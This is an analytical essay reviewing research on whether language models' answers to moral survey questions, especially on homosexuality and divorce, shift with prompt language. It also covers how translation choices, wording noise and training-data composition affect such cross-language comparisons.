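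The researchers used the survey's official wording in each language, so the model and the survey respondents answered nearly the same question. In countries where interviewers show the scale on a printed card, the researchers wrote the numbers into the question. They also added a short instruction to answer without comment, and used ChatGPT to translate both additions. They asked each question ten times per language, with the randomness setting at its usual value of 1, and averaged the answers.

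The model's answers changed with the language, but when the researchers grouped languages by how similar the answers were, the groups didn't clearly match language families. The researchers then compared the model's answers with those of the public in each country, using two measures. One was the correlation across items, which is high when the model and the public rank the acts in a similar order, even if the model is more lenient about all of them. The other was the average distance in points between their answers. On both measures, the model matched the public best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

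For every pair of countries, the researchers compared how far apart the two publics were across the survey items with how far apart the model's answers for those countries were. If the model followed local opinion, the two distances would be similar. Instead, WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) were generally much closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys. Within each of the two groups, countries tended to be slightly farther apart in the model's answers, except those that share a language.

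Most of this convergence came from five items: homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. The model's answers on these items clustered around the values typical of WEIRD countries, whatever the language.

GPT-4o-mini's answers don't cluster this way on every moral question. Its answers on political violence varied more between countries than the public's did, so the model can give different answers in different languages. Nor is it permissive about everything, since its answers condemned tax cheating, bribery, fare dodging and false benefit claims almost everywhere, and more harshly than most publics did. The narrow range on sexuality and divorce therefore probably reflects something about how the model treats those subjects.

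The paper contradicts itself on the direction of the mismatch. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than people in non-WEIRD countries on these five items. But the discussion describes compression towards WEIRD countries, where people accept these acts more, and that would make the model more permissive than people in non-WEIRD countries. The negative differences reported for non-WEIRD countries also mean that the model was more permissive, because the appendix defines the difference as the survey value minus the model's value.

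The definition alone doesn't settle the direction of the differences, because the paper uses signs inconsistently. It also describes the model's harsher answers on bribery and tax cheating as negative differences, which requires subtracting the other way round. The scale is better evidence because it limits how strict a model can be. Jordan's mean on homosexuality is about 1.3 and the lowest possible answer is 1, so a model could be at most about 0.3 points stricter than Jordanians, and any large difference must be in the permissive direction. The "more restrictive" sentence is therefore most likely a mistake, at least for homosexuality. On divorce, the public in a country with moderate views could still be more lenient than the model.

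The model's answers may still have moved slightly towards local opinion in Arabic. The paper doesn't give the change from English to Arabic for each item, so the share of the gap between the English answers and local opinion that this movement closed can't be calculated. But if the Arabic answers on homosexuality remained near the WEIRD range, that share must have been well below 1 for a country like Jordan. Aksoy's results for the same model, GPT-4o-mini, are consistent with this. Its concern with purity rose detectably in Arabic, but by far too little to make a permissive model answer like a typical Jordanian respondent.

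Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found a similar narrowing when they compared the morals that models and people drew from stories in several languages. The models' answers varied markedly less between languages than people's did, and concentrated on a smaller set of widely shared values. The study isn't about sexuality, but it makes it less likely that the narrowing comes only from the survey format.

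### One language, many publics

Vicario and colleagues gave each country a single score by weighting the model's answers in each language by the share of interviews conducted in that language. Interviews in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia were entirely in Arabic, so one set of Arabic answers stands for all seven countries. Morocco and Jordan therefore get the same score, which can't match both populations because acceptance in the Arab Barometer was three times as high in Morocco as in Jordan.

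Chinese has the same problem. A single entry for Mandarin covers mainland China, Taiwan, Macao and 99.5% of the Hong Kong interviews. Taiwan legalised same-sex marriage in 2019, but mainland China has not. People in Taiwan mostly write traditional characters and people on the mainland mostly write simplified ones. A comparison with one Chinese entry can't show whether the model's answers differ between the two scripts, but a researcher could check by prompting it in each.

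In Kenya, 86% of the interviews were in English and 14% in Swahili. Suppose the model answered 8 in English and 2 in Swahili (again invented values). The weighted score for Kenya would be 0.86 × 8 + 0.14 × 2 ≈ 7.2. Even if the Swahili answer matched Kenyan opinion closely, this score would not, because it comes mostly from the English answer. A poor fit for Kenya is therefore hardly evidence about how well the Swahili answers match local opinion.

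Sources don't always agree on which languages a survey used. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* lists only a Swahili questionnaire for Kenya. For India it lists Bengali, English, Hindi, Marathi, Punjabi and Telugu, whereas Vicario and colleagues assign all Indian interviews to Hindi. If many of those interviews were in other languages, the Indian comparison sets the model's Hindi answers against those of people who may not use Hindi. Researchers interested in Hindi would do better to compare the model with respondents interviewed in Hindi, if the survey file records the interview language.

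English is also widely used in countries where very few people accept homosexuality. Most Kenyan respondents took the survey in English, as did 55% of Nigerians. If a model's answers followed the majority of people who use a language, its English answers would reflect opinion in Kenya and Nigeria as well as in the United States. But the English answers that Tao and colleagues collected resembled Western opinion, probably because Americans and Europeans have written far more of the English text and training examples. If so, the amount of text each population has written matters more than its number of speakers, and survey majorities are only a rough guide to what a model has learned in any language.

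### Do native-language prompts improve the fit?

If prompting a model in the local language makes its answers reflect local opinion, they should match a country's survey results better in that language than in English. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* tested this for ten countries with eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The languages were Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. The study pooled 144 World Values Survey (WVS) questions and gave no separate result for sexuality or marriage.

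Like Daryani and colleagues, they asked each model for the whole distribution of answers. They then measured how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn the model's distribution into the public's. They divided this distance by the largest possible one and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 means a perfect match.

Averaged over the models, the score for China was 0.812 with English prompts and 0.837 with Chinese ones, so Chinese prompts removed about 13% of the mismatch. On a question with ten options, the average shift needed to match China's answers would fall from about 1.7 points to 1.5. German prompts also removed about 13% of the mismatch with Germany. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V3's mismatch with China shrank by a quarter, while GPT-5 matched Germany very slightly less well in German than in English.

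The improvement was small but widespread. Using the local language helped in more than 82% of the 240 comparisons, some of which used prompts that also named the country or gave examples of its survey results. It helped more in larger versions of Qwen, a family of open models from China, than in smaller ones.

These results support a limited version of the local-majority explanation. The model was prompted to answer according to its "understanding of how humans may respond". A model that reads this in Chinese may reasonably estimate how Chinese people would respond, but a model asked for its own judgment of homosexuality has less reason to do so. The study shows that changing the language can improve a model's estimate of public opinion, which is not quite the same as changing the model's own judgment.

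The finding doesn't hold in every study either. Durmus and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude in 2023 and found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish didn't bring its answers closer to those of people who speak those languages. They measured its answers by the probabilities it assigned to each option, which tend to concentrate on one or two options more than human answers do. The later study's different method or newer models may explain why its result differed. The languages tested matter too. The later study didn't include Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, and Zahraei and colleagues found that native-language prompts matched Middle Eastern surveys less well than English prompts did.

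Danish and Dutch offer a cleaner test than Arabic or Spanish, because most speakers of each live in one country. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) used both, along with English and Portuguese, in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. They had three Gemma models from Google and three OpenAI models generate replies from an imaginary survey of ten random people on a topic. They named no country, so the language was the only clue to whose opinions the replies should reflect. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the models tested, labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with the share in real survey data.

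In Dutch, five of the six models matched American values better than local ones. In Danish three did, and in Portuguese none did. A strong local-majority effect should have been easiest to see in Danish and Dutch, so these results are evidence against one, at least for models of that generation. GPT-4o, the most recent OpenAI model in the study, showed less American bias in Danish than GPT-3.5-turbo.

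Noise makes the comparison less decisive than it looks. National value profiles in the study mostly correlated with each other at 0.7 to 0.95, so many positions have similar relative popularity among Danes and Americans. No model's correlation with any public exceeded about 0.4, which makes it hard to tell which of two similar publics a model resembles more. The models also contradicted themselves more often than repeated samples of human respondents did, and a model's consistency predicted a good fit with a public better than its skill in the language did.

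Rystrøm and colleagues found no reliable link between how well a model handles a language and how closely its answers match local values. Within the Gemma family, models with better scores on language tests matched the local public better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this held only for English, and in Dutch the models with better scores matched the public less well. Developers therefore can't assume that a model with better Arabic will give answers closer to Arab opinion.

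Danish and Dutch would also be useful for studying sexuality, because the local-majority explanation predicts a change in the opposite direction from Arabic. In Pew's 2019 survey, 92% of people in the Netherlands said that society should accept homosexuality, 20 points more than in the United States. If answers follow local majorities, Dutch answers should be more favourable than English ones, whereas a weaker command of Dutch would make them less favourable. Rystrøm and colleagues report only overall results, but anyone could run this test with a single survey item, as long as the model's English score was not already near the top of the scale.

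Language may also affect the answers to some questions but not others. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from European values surveys, using the surveys' own translations. Some questions got the same answer in every language, while others got answers that differed consistently between languages. An average over 144 questions, or over all moral topics, could therefore hide either a large effect on answers about homosexuality or the lack of one.

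### Models can estimate opinion they don't adopt

Recent models mostly have good information about public opinion outside the West, so poor information probably doesn't explain the compressed answers. Daryani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how adults in each of 40 countries would answer ten survey questions, including those on homosexuality and abortion. They converted the estimates into positions on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of this map.

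When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' estimates were on average between 0.49 and 0.62 units from each country's latest survey position. Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. The estimates for Iran were the most accurate, with an average error of 0.09. The estimates for Egypt were among the least accurate, with an average error of 0.30 and a range from 0.12 for Gemini to 0.48 for Qwen. Egypt's position is also based on fewer questions, since those on homosexuality and abortion were among the ones dropped.

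The models generally didn't understate the differences between countries either. The spread between countries was close to the real one for GPT-5.5 and Gemini on both axes. Claude was the main exception, with only 65% of the real spread between traditional and secular countries. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini's answers on sexual and bioethical questions converged when only the language changed. The models are two years apart and the tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that a model can hold fairly accurate information about what Jordanians think and not use it when someone merely writes in Arabic.

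The models' estimates averaged 4.32 for homosexuality, compared with 3.58 among survey respondents, and 4.14 for abortion, compared with 3.23. Part of these differences may come from how the averages combine countries and years. Three of the four models also placed countries too far towards self-expression, the axis that includes acceptance of homosexuality. Even answers meant to reproduce local opinion might therefore be somewhat too permissive.

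Models' estimates can also be out of date. For countries whose values had measurably changed, Gemini's estimates best matched survey waves that were on average 4.5 years older than the latest one, and Claude's best matched waves that were 7 years older. Adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. Where acceptance is rising, relying on outdated estimates would make a model's answers more conservative, which would partly offset its permissive error.

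These findings indicate that the model has information about local opinion. It is still unclear whether an Arabic or Hindi prompt causes the model to use that information, as the local-majority explanation requires. The small improvements with Chinese and German prompts suggest that the prompt's language sometimes has this effect when the task is to predict how people answer.

### The Chinese ratings as a test

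Chinese is a good test because mainland opinion on homosexuality is closer to Arab opinion than to American opinion. In Pew's 2013 survey, 60% of Americans, 21% of people in China and 3% of Jordanians said that society should accept homosexuality. Yet GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese. If ratings even roughly followed local majorities, the Chinese scores should have been lower than the English ones and closer to the Arabic ones.

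The conflict is less complete than it appears. The Chinese scores were described only as "relatively high", so they may not have equalled the English ones. If they were a little lower, the three languages would still rank in the same order as the three publics, and only the size of the Chinese shift would fail to match public opinion. The Pew figure for China is also old, and opinion there may have changed since.

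Another possible explanation is that the models' answers follow the majority of writers rather than the majority of the public. This is plausible, since the writers include people in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and people who write online are younger and better educated than the public as a whole. But surveys can't test this hypothesis, and it would also have to apply to Arabic. People who write online in Arabic are presumably younger than the public too, yet the Arabic scores fell.

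The better fit with Chinese prompts doesn't show that answers about homosexuality follow local majorities either. That result averages 144 questions on topics from politics to trust, so a model could move closer to Chinese opinion overall without moving closer on homosexuality. It also came from estimates of how people would respond, whereas the ratings test asked for the model's own evaluation. When prompted in English, DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company built, fitted Chinese opinion poorly and American opinion well, much as GPT-4 did.

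The models may instead respond to how religious the writing in a language tends to be, and only indirectly to what its speakers think of homosexuality. That would fit the Arabic ratings, which were lower for homosexuality and higher for religion, and the lower purity scores that Aksoy found in Chinese. Mainland China's public is largely secular but mostly rejected homosexuality in 2013, so the high Chinese scores on homosexuality favour the explanation based on religion over the one based on local opinion. But this is still a guess. The Chinese answers that agreed with anti-abortion opinions don't fit it well, and a proper test would need several more languages whose speakers are secular but sexually conservative.

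## Translation, wording and random variation

Researchers need to know how much wording and chance contribute to a cross-language difference before they attribute it to religion or public opinion. For example, a lower score in Arabic is poor evidence of local influence if the Arabic question was worded more harshly than the English one.

### Words that change the question

Arabic has several words for homosexuality, and some are pejorative. *Al-mithliyya al-jinsiyya*, roughly "sexual sameness", is the neutral modern term. *Al-shudhudh al-jinsi* means "sexual deviance", but many speakers use it as the ordinary word for homosexuality. *Liwat*, which comes from the name of the prophet Lot, is the term in Islamic law for sex between men and is close in meaning to "sodomy". A model would probably answer more severely when a question uses either of the harsher terms, because writers who condemn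 homosexuality use them more often.

National teams prepare their own questionnaires for the World Values Survey (WVS), so the term may differ between Arabic-speaking countries. Anyone comparing a model's answers with those of Egyptians or Jordanians should check which word interviewers in that country read out.

"Justifiable" is harder to translate. The Arabic *mubarrar* is close to "justified", with a hint of "excused". *Ja'iz* means "permissible", and in a religious context it means that Islamic law permits the act. If the question uses *ja'iz*, a model's answer of 1 for homosexuality could describe what most Islamic jurists teach rather than express the model's own judgment. Hindi borrowed the same word as *jayaz*, which usually means "legitimate" with no reference to religious law.

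The choice of words can also give a question a religious meaning. In Arabic, *zawaj* is the general word for marriage, while *nikah* often refers to the Islamic marriage contract. With *nikah*, a question about whether two men may marry becomes one about whether a religious contract between them would be valid. For premarital sex, a translator could write "sexual relations before marriage" or choose *zina*, an offence in Islamic law that includes adultery. Many people who accept premarital sex condemn adultery, so *zina* would lower even their scores. The everyday word for divorce, *talaq*, is also the legal term for a husband's repudiation of his wife, and a respondent might object to repudiation but not to divorce by agreement.

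Small changes in the scale labels matter too. If a translator shortens "never justifiable" to "not justifiable", people who would allow rare exceptions can choose 1 instead of 2 or 3. Shortening "always justifiable" to "justifiable" can push answers higher at the other end of the scale. A translation with only one of these changes would shift the average.

### Two translations, there and back

A common check is back-translation, in which a second translator who has not seen the original translates the question back into English. The examples here are illustrations, not official survey wording.

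Back-translation is good at catching lost or added content but much worse at catching a change of tone. For example, "To what extent can homosexuality be justified?" could be translated into Arabic as *Ila ayy hadd yumkin tabrir al-shudhudh al-jinsi?* A literal back-translation, "To what extent can sexual deviance be justified?", would reveal the condemning term. But a translator who regards *al-shudhudh al-jinsi* as the ordinary term would write "homosexuality", and nobody would notice the problem because the result would match the original exactly.

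A first Swahili translation might be *Ushoga unaweza kuhalalishwa kwa kiasi gani?*, which literally means "To what extent can male homosexuality be legalised?" *Ushoga* refers mainly to men and is often derogatory. *Kuhalalisha*, from the Arabic *halal*, means to make something lawful. A model could therefore give a low score because sex between men is illegal in Kenya and Tanzania.

A more neutral version is *Mapenzi ya jinsia moja yanakubalika kwa kiasi gani?*, or "How acceptable is same-sex love?" This removes the slur and the reference to law, but it is about love instead of homosexuality in general. The verb is also ambiguous, since *yanakubalika* can mean "is acceptable" or "is accepted". The second reading calls for an estimate of public opinion in East Africa, so a low score would be correct but would not show whether the model judges same-sex love acceptable. A researcher could easily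 mistake that score for evidence that the model's own judgments in Swahili follow local majorities.

### What each kind of translation controls for

| Method | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Lost or added content | Differences of tone |
| Human translation | Words that are wrong in context | One person's choice of term |
| Official survey wording | Differences between the model's question and the one people answered | Differences between the official Arabic and English versions |
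| Several independent translations | Dependence on one wording | A loaded term that every translator chooses |

Piper used human translators, so her test of advice is unlikely to contain gross translation errors. Vicario and colleagues used the official survey wording, which was the better choice for comparing a model with the public in each country. If the official Arabic term is harsh, the human respondents also answered questions that used it.

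Official wording is less helpful for measuring the cross-language difference D, and it can create false support for the local-majority explanation. Suppose a harsh official term lowers both the model's Arabic score and the average among Arabic-speaking respondents. The model then appears to have moved towards local opinion, although the same word may have lowered both scores. This is unlikely to matter much for homosexuality in Jordan, where opinion is so one-sided, but it could matter for divorce.

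Several independent translations show how much the answer depends on wording. They don't help if every translator picks the same loaded term, so it is better to vary the term deliberately, and to do so in English too. In this invented example, a researcher asks about "homosexuality" and "sexual deviance" in both languages:

| Prompt language | Neutral term | Condemning term |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 5 |
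| Arabic | 8 | 4 |

If she had compared the neutral English term with the condemning Arabic one, D would have been −5. With matching terms, D is −1 in both columns, so the choice of word would have accounted for four of the five points. She could also avoid the noun by describing the situation, for example two men who live together as a couple.

The four points would still matter to some users, because someone who normally writes *al-shudhudh al-jinsi* would get the harsher answer whether or not a researcher regards the difference as a translation artefact.

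### Translation can also hide a difference

A translated question may fail to bring out something a model has learned, although most worries about translation concern differences that it creates. Morch and Braun (2026) tested this in German in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*. They started with 45,540 pairs of English sentences, in which one sentence states a stereotype about queer people and the other makes the same claim about, for instance, straight people.

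Google Translate produced the first German version. It translated "queer" as *seltsam* ("strange") about 8,000 times and "straight" as *gerade* ("straight", as in a line) about 10,000 times. The researchers corrected these errors and gave the people in the sentences German names. In all, they changed 64% of the translations.

Morch and Braun also surveyed 103 queer German speakers about prejudice they had encountered and turned the replies into 387 new sentence pairs. They then measured how often each of eight models assigned a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence in a pair. The average was 49.3% for the translated pairs and 56.3% for the pairs based on the survey. Morch and Braun suggest that the translated sentences lack the idioms German writers usually use to express these stereotypes.

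The two sets are harder to compare because they contain different mixes of identities. Non-binary identities make up 26.4% of the community set and 3.8% of the translated one. The models' scores for non-binary people were unusually low in the community set, so this difference doesn't explain why the community average is higher. If each identity had the same weight as in the translated set, the community average would rise to about 60%.

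The variation between models is a bigger problem. Five models scored higher on the community set and three scored lower, with differences ranging from 27 points higher for German BERT to 19 points lower for XLM-RoBERTa. All eight models are small and old, and none is a chatbot. The study makes it plausible that translated questions miss some local prejudice, but it can't show how often this happens in current models. An Arabic questionnaire translated from English might likewise miss disapproval that Arabic writers express in terms of family honour.

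### Bilingual people also answer differently

Bilingual people may answer a question differently in each language even when the translation is accurate, because language can affect which ideas come to mind and which answers seem socially acceptable. Political scientists have tested this by randomly assigning bilinguals to an interview language, so the two groups should hold the same views on average.

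Margit Tavits and Efrén Pérez, whose work is the best known in this area, ran three large experiments in Sweden for *Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality* (2019). Swedish has a gender-neutral pronoun alongside the words for "he" and "she". People who used the neutral pronoun thought less readily of men than people who used the masculine one, and they expressed more favourable attitudes towards women and LGBT people in public life. The feminine pronoun had similar effects. The experiments didn't involve switching languages, which limits their use as a comparison for language models, but they show that a single word can affect attitudes to LGBT people within one language, even without any mistranslation.

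*Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality* (Pérez and Tavits, 2019) reports an experiment that assigned 1,200 people who spoke both Estonian and Russian to an interview in one of the two languages. Russian grammar marks gender throughout, while Estonian grammar does not. People interviewed in Estonian expressed somewhat more liberal views on gender equality.

A faulty translation could have produced the same result. In a second experiment, the effect appeared again for attitudes about gender but not for attitudes with no obvious connection to gender. This is evidence against a general tendency to agree more, or answer more cautiously, in one language, but it doesn't rule out a bad translation of the gender questions alone. Pérez and Tavits also found some evidence that the effect weakened when they drew attention to social norms, which is easier to explain if the language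 influenced how people thought about the questions than if the translation was faulty.

The effect isn't limited to gender. In *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions*, Pérez and Tavits (2018) ran two experiments with bilingual adults and found that ethnic considerations weighed more heavily in the political judgments of people interviewed in a minority language. In *Voicing Politics* (2022), a WashU article about their book of the same name, Tavits complains that researchers usually treat the interview language as "background noise".

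Some differences between bilinguals' answers come from the questions. In *Language Barriers*, Velez, Saavedra Cisneros and Gomez (2024) randomly gave English or Spanish forms to 3,026 bilingual Latinos across four studies. They found differential item functioning in questions about identity, attitudes and political knowledge, meaning that people with the same underlying attitude or knowledge tend to answer an item differently depending on the version they receive. Researchers can detect this by comparing an item with others that measure the same thing. If respondents given the Spanish form score lower on one item but not on the related ones, that item may work differently in Spanish.

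The same comparison would help with models. If a model's score for homosexuality falls in Arabic but its rating of gay couples as parents stays the same, the wording of the first question is worth checking. The related questions must use different terms, because a loaded word shared by all of them would lower all the scores.

Bilingual people could also provide a benchmark. Suppose bilinguals were randomly given the Arabic or English version of the homosexuality item, and the two groups' average answers differed by half a point, while a model's D was −3. Wording then probably wouldn't explain most of the model's difference, though people and models may react differently to the same word. Neither experiment described above provides this benchmark for homosexuality, because the Estonian one was about gender equality and the Swedish one changed pronouns.

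### How much rewording moves an answer

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much models' survey answers vary for reasons unrelated to culture. They gave 12 models the ten survey items that Tao and colleagues had used, all in English. To measure sampling noise, they repeated one prompt ten times. To measure sensitivity to wording, they kept the survey question the same and used 30 opening lines, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone.

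They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repetitions + spread across opening lines) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means that a model's answers vary more with chance and wording than the models' average answers differ from each other. The ratio was above 1 in 49 (42%) of the 117 combinations of model and question that had enough answers.

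Homosexuality was one of the more reliable items, with a median ratio of 0.57, compared with 1.38 for abortion, the highest median. This is partly because GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B rated homosexuality 10 whenever they gave a usable answer, so their measured noise is zero. The paper's discussion includes Phi-3 Mini in this group, but its full results show that Phi-3 Mini's answers had a spread of about 1.5 points. AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, was at the other extreme, with a ratio of 2.77. Its answers on homosexuality varied by about 3 points across repetitions and by about 3 points across opening lines. Llama 3.1 has no ratio for the item because it refused to answer under all 30 opening lines.

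A model that always answers 10 in English is easy to measure, but random variation in its Arabic answers is also most easily mistaken for stricter views.

The ratio was also designed for comparing models, so a low value doesn't mean that a comparison between languages is reliable. The models' average answers on homosexuality had a spread of 2.16 points, so the same noise is a much bigger problem when a model's D is only −1. The reliability of a comparison between languages depends on how large the noise is relative to the size of D.

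Tone had a large effect on some models. Changing it moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map that combines the ten answers, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. On average, both the friendly and the combative tones pushed models towards secular and self-expressive values. This matters for translation because languages express politeness differently. A Hindi translator must choose between the formal *aap* and the familiar *tum* for "you", a distinction the English word doesn't mark.

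### From rewording to a margin of error

Nguyen and Ahmad report that Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on homosexuality had a standard deviation of 1.23 points across the 30 opening lines. They also report that 25 of 29 variants produced an answer different from the model's most common one. These statements can't both be right, because the scale uses whole numbers.

The standard deviation of 1.23 is consistent with the count of 25 differing answers. According to a caption in the paper, the count compares the other 29 answers with the answer to the first opening line, not with the most common answer. That first answer was unusual, and the rest could have been fairly similar. If 25 of the 30 answers had differed from the most common one, no number could have appeared more than five times, and the standard deviation would have been at least about 1.7, the value for five each of six neighbouring numbers.

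The first opening line described the respondent as "an average human being", the description Tao and colleagues had used. A researcher who tried only that line would have recorded an answer that Claude gave with just four of the other 29 opening lines.

The spread of 1.23 can be turned into a standard error for D. Suppose a researcher uses k wordings in each language, the wordings vary independently, and the spread s is the same in both languages. The average in each language then has a variance of s²/k. The variances add when she subtracts one average from the other, so

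standard error of D = s × √(2/k) = 1.23 × √(2/k)

| Wordings per language (k) | Standard error of D |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.74 points |
| 5 | 0.78 points |
| 10 | 0.55 points |
| 30 | 0.32 points |

In the invented example earlier, D was −3.0, with a standard error of 0.34 from sampling alone. If the researcher had used only one wording in each language, the standard error from wording would be 1.74, and the combined error about 1.77. D would then be only 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of about 2. Asking the same question a hundred times would hardly help, because repetition reduces sampling noise but not the effect of the wording. With ten wordings in each language, the same difference would be more than five standard errors from zero, ignoring sampling noise. Detecting a difference of one point would take about a dozen wordings per language.

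She can get a more precise estimate by translating the same ten opening lines into Arabic and comparing each line with its translation. If "a world citizen" raises the score in both languages, much of that effect cancels out. If the wording effects in the two languages had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for ten pairs would fall from 0.55 to 0.39.

These figures are more likely too low than too high for a real translation. Nguyen and Ahmad changed only the opening line, and only in English, whereas two Arabic translations may use different words for homosexuality. The formula also assumes that wording effects are random. If all ten Arabic versions contain *al-shudhudh al-jinsi*, their average will be precise but will still include the effect of that term.

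The March 2026 ratings suggested a typical gap of a little over one point when converted to the survey scale, which is smaller than the standard error for a single wording. But random wording effects wouldn't usually lower the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion together while raising those for religion. A series of harsh Arabic terms could explain the lower scores, but not the higher ones for religion. Agreement between the four models does little to rule out a wording effect if they all received the same Arabic terms.

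### Evidence that models are fairly consistent

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), an older study, found less instability. It used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. GPT-4 wrote the questions, paraphrased them and translated them between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The study measured how much a model's probabilities for supporting or opposing something changed between versions of a question. Large models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, were relatively consistent across both paraphrases and translations. On English paraphrases, they were about as consistent as the human participants.

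When questions were paraphrased, answers about LGBTQ+ rights were among the most consistent and answers about abortion were among the least. Nguyen and Ahmad later found the same contrast between homosexuality and abortion with different models and questions, so it probably isn't an accident of either test. Their abortion question defines 10 before 1 on the response scale, while their homosexuality question defines 1 first, but nobody has tested whether this order affects the abortion question's reliability.

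The 2024 results don't contradict a spread of 1.23 points. A model that moves from 9 to 7 on the survey scale may still clearly support gay rights. One of the LGBTQ+ questions was whether businesses may refuse service on religious grounds, which is a separate question from whether homosexuality is justifiable. Moore and colleagues also didn't include Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. Their data may understate how consistent the models were, because human annotators judged that only 69% of the Chinese, German and Japanese paraphrases they checked asked the same thing.

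Further training generally made models less consistent than their pretrained versions, especially on controversial subjects. After further training, Llama 3 contradicted itself on euthanasia almost as much as the measure allowed, but hardly at all on women's rights. Its pretrained version was about equally consistent on both subjects.

### When the method changes the conclusion

Libovický translated his English questions with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the German and Czech results using the official survey versions for reference. He also made the questions less personal to avoid refusals, for example by changing "your life" to "human life". That may be necessary, but it means the model and the public answer slightly different questions.

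Rewording an item to avoid refusals can also make it less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the original item on how important God is in the respondent's life. The reworded item had a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.45, the highest of the ten items. The ratio fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording. Softening the homosexuality item in Arabic to get more answers could cause the same problem, so a researcher who does this should at least test the softened version in English too.

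The choice of statistic can also change the conclusion about whether random sampling makes a model's answers more like the public's. When Llama 3 gave only a number, random sampling brought its average answers closer to those of the American public than always taking the most likely answer did, reducing the squared distance from 0.098 to 0.073. But on a measure that compares the full distributions of answers, the mismatch grew from 1.71 to 2.99.

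Even a close match on every item may be misleading, because people's opinions come in clusters. Someone who accepts homosexuality is more likely to accept abortion and divorce too. Libovický calculated how strongly each pair of answers was correlated, both among people and across a model's conversations, and measured the distance between these patterns. The distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between countries and from about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people.

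Mistral with reasoning and sampling matched Americans' average answers best, and had a distance of 1.62. Its answers to different questions were too closely related to one another, as if each conversation came from a person with unusually uniform opinions. A model answering in Arabic could therefore match the Egyptian averages on divorce and abortion and still combine those views in ways that few Egyptians do.

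## What the prompt language tells the model

The language of a prompt could affect a model's answer in several ways. A question in Arabic activates patterns that the model learned from Arabic text. It is also evidence that the user comes from an Arabic-speaking country, which could change the model's advice. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the language of that reasoning might also affect the answer.

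### Text learned in each language

The amount of text available for training varies widely by language. In recent collections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining, more than two-fifths of the pages are in English. Arabic accounts for less than 1%, Hindi about 0.2% and Swahili roughly 0.01%. Developers filter this material and add other sources, so the proportions in a training set will differ.

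The kind of text probably matters as well. A language with few web pages may be represented largely by news sites, Wikipedia and translations of the Bible. If most of the Swahili pages that mention *ushoga* are sermons and reports of arrests, a model will learn to continue a sentence about it with disapproval, even if Swahili speakers' private opinions vary. English pages on the subject also include novels, advice columns and court rulings in favour of same-sex marriage. This account is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because developers of the large commercial models don't publish how much of their text in each language is religious, legal or journalistic.

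There is better evidence that models match public opinion more closely in languages with more online text. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi et al., 2024) compared models' answers with World Values Survey results for 21 country-language pairs, using 94 questions that native speakers had checked. The amount of online text in the language accounted for 44% of the variation in how well GPT-4o matched public opinion, and 72% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. The error rate was more than five times higher in the languages with the least text than in those with the most.

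These correlations don't establish that the text shaped the values. Languages with a lot of online text are mostly spoken in richer countries, where opinion tends to be closer to the models' usual Western answers. A model that gave the same liberal answer in every language would match German opinion fairly well and Tanzanian opinion badly, which would produce much the same pattern. The study also measures the size of the errors, not their direction, so it doesn't show whether more Arabic text would make a model stricter or more lenient about homosexuality.

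Tracing phrases back to the training data, as Farid and colleagues did, doesn't show whether the text in a language causes a model to answer differently in that language, but an experiment could. Researchers could take an open pretrained model, train one copy further on Arabic religious writing and another on the same amount of Arabic news, and ask both copies about homosexuality and divorce in Arabic and English. If the copies' answers differed in Arabic but not in English, the Arabic text would be a cause of the difference between languages. If their answers differed equally in both languages, the new text would have changed the model's judgments in general.

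### Weaker reasoning in Hindi and Swahili

A shortage of text could also make a model worse at reasoning in a language without giving it different values. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* They gave ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the Defining Issues Test, a moral psychology test, in English, Chinese, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. Respondents read a dilemma, decide what the person in it should do, and rank the considerations that mattered most. They score higher the more weight they give to general principles such as rights and justice (called post-conventional reasoning) over self-interest or existing rules.

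All three models scored substantially lower in Hindi and Swahili than in the other four languages, which showed no clear pattern. This split matches the amount of training text, which is smallest for Hindi and Swahili. If the scores reflected culture, Chinese and Russian should have differed clearly from English too.

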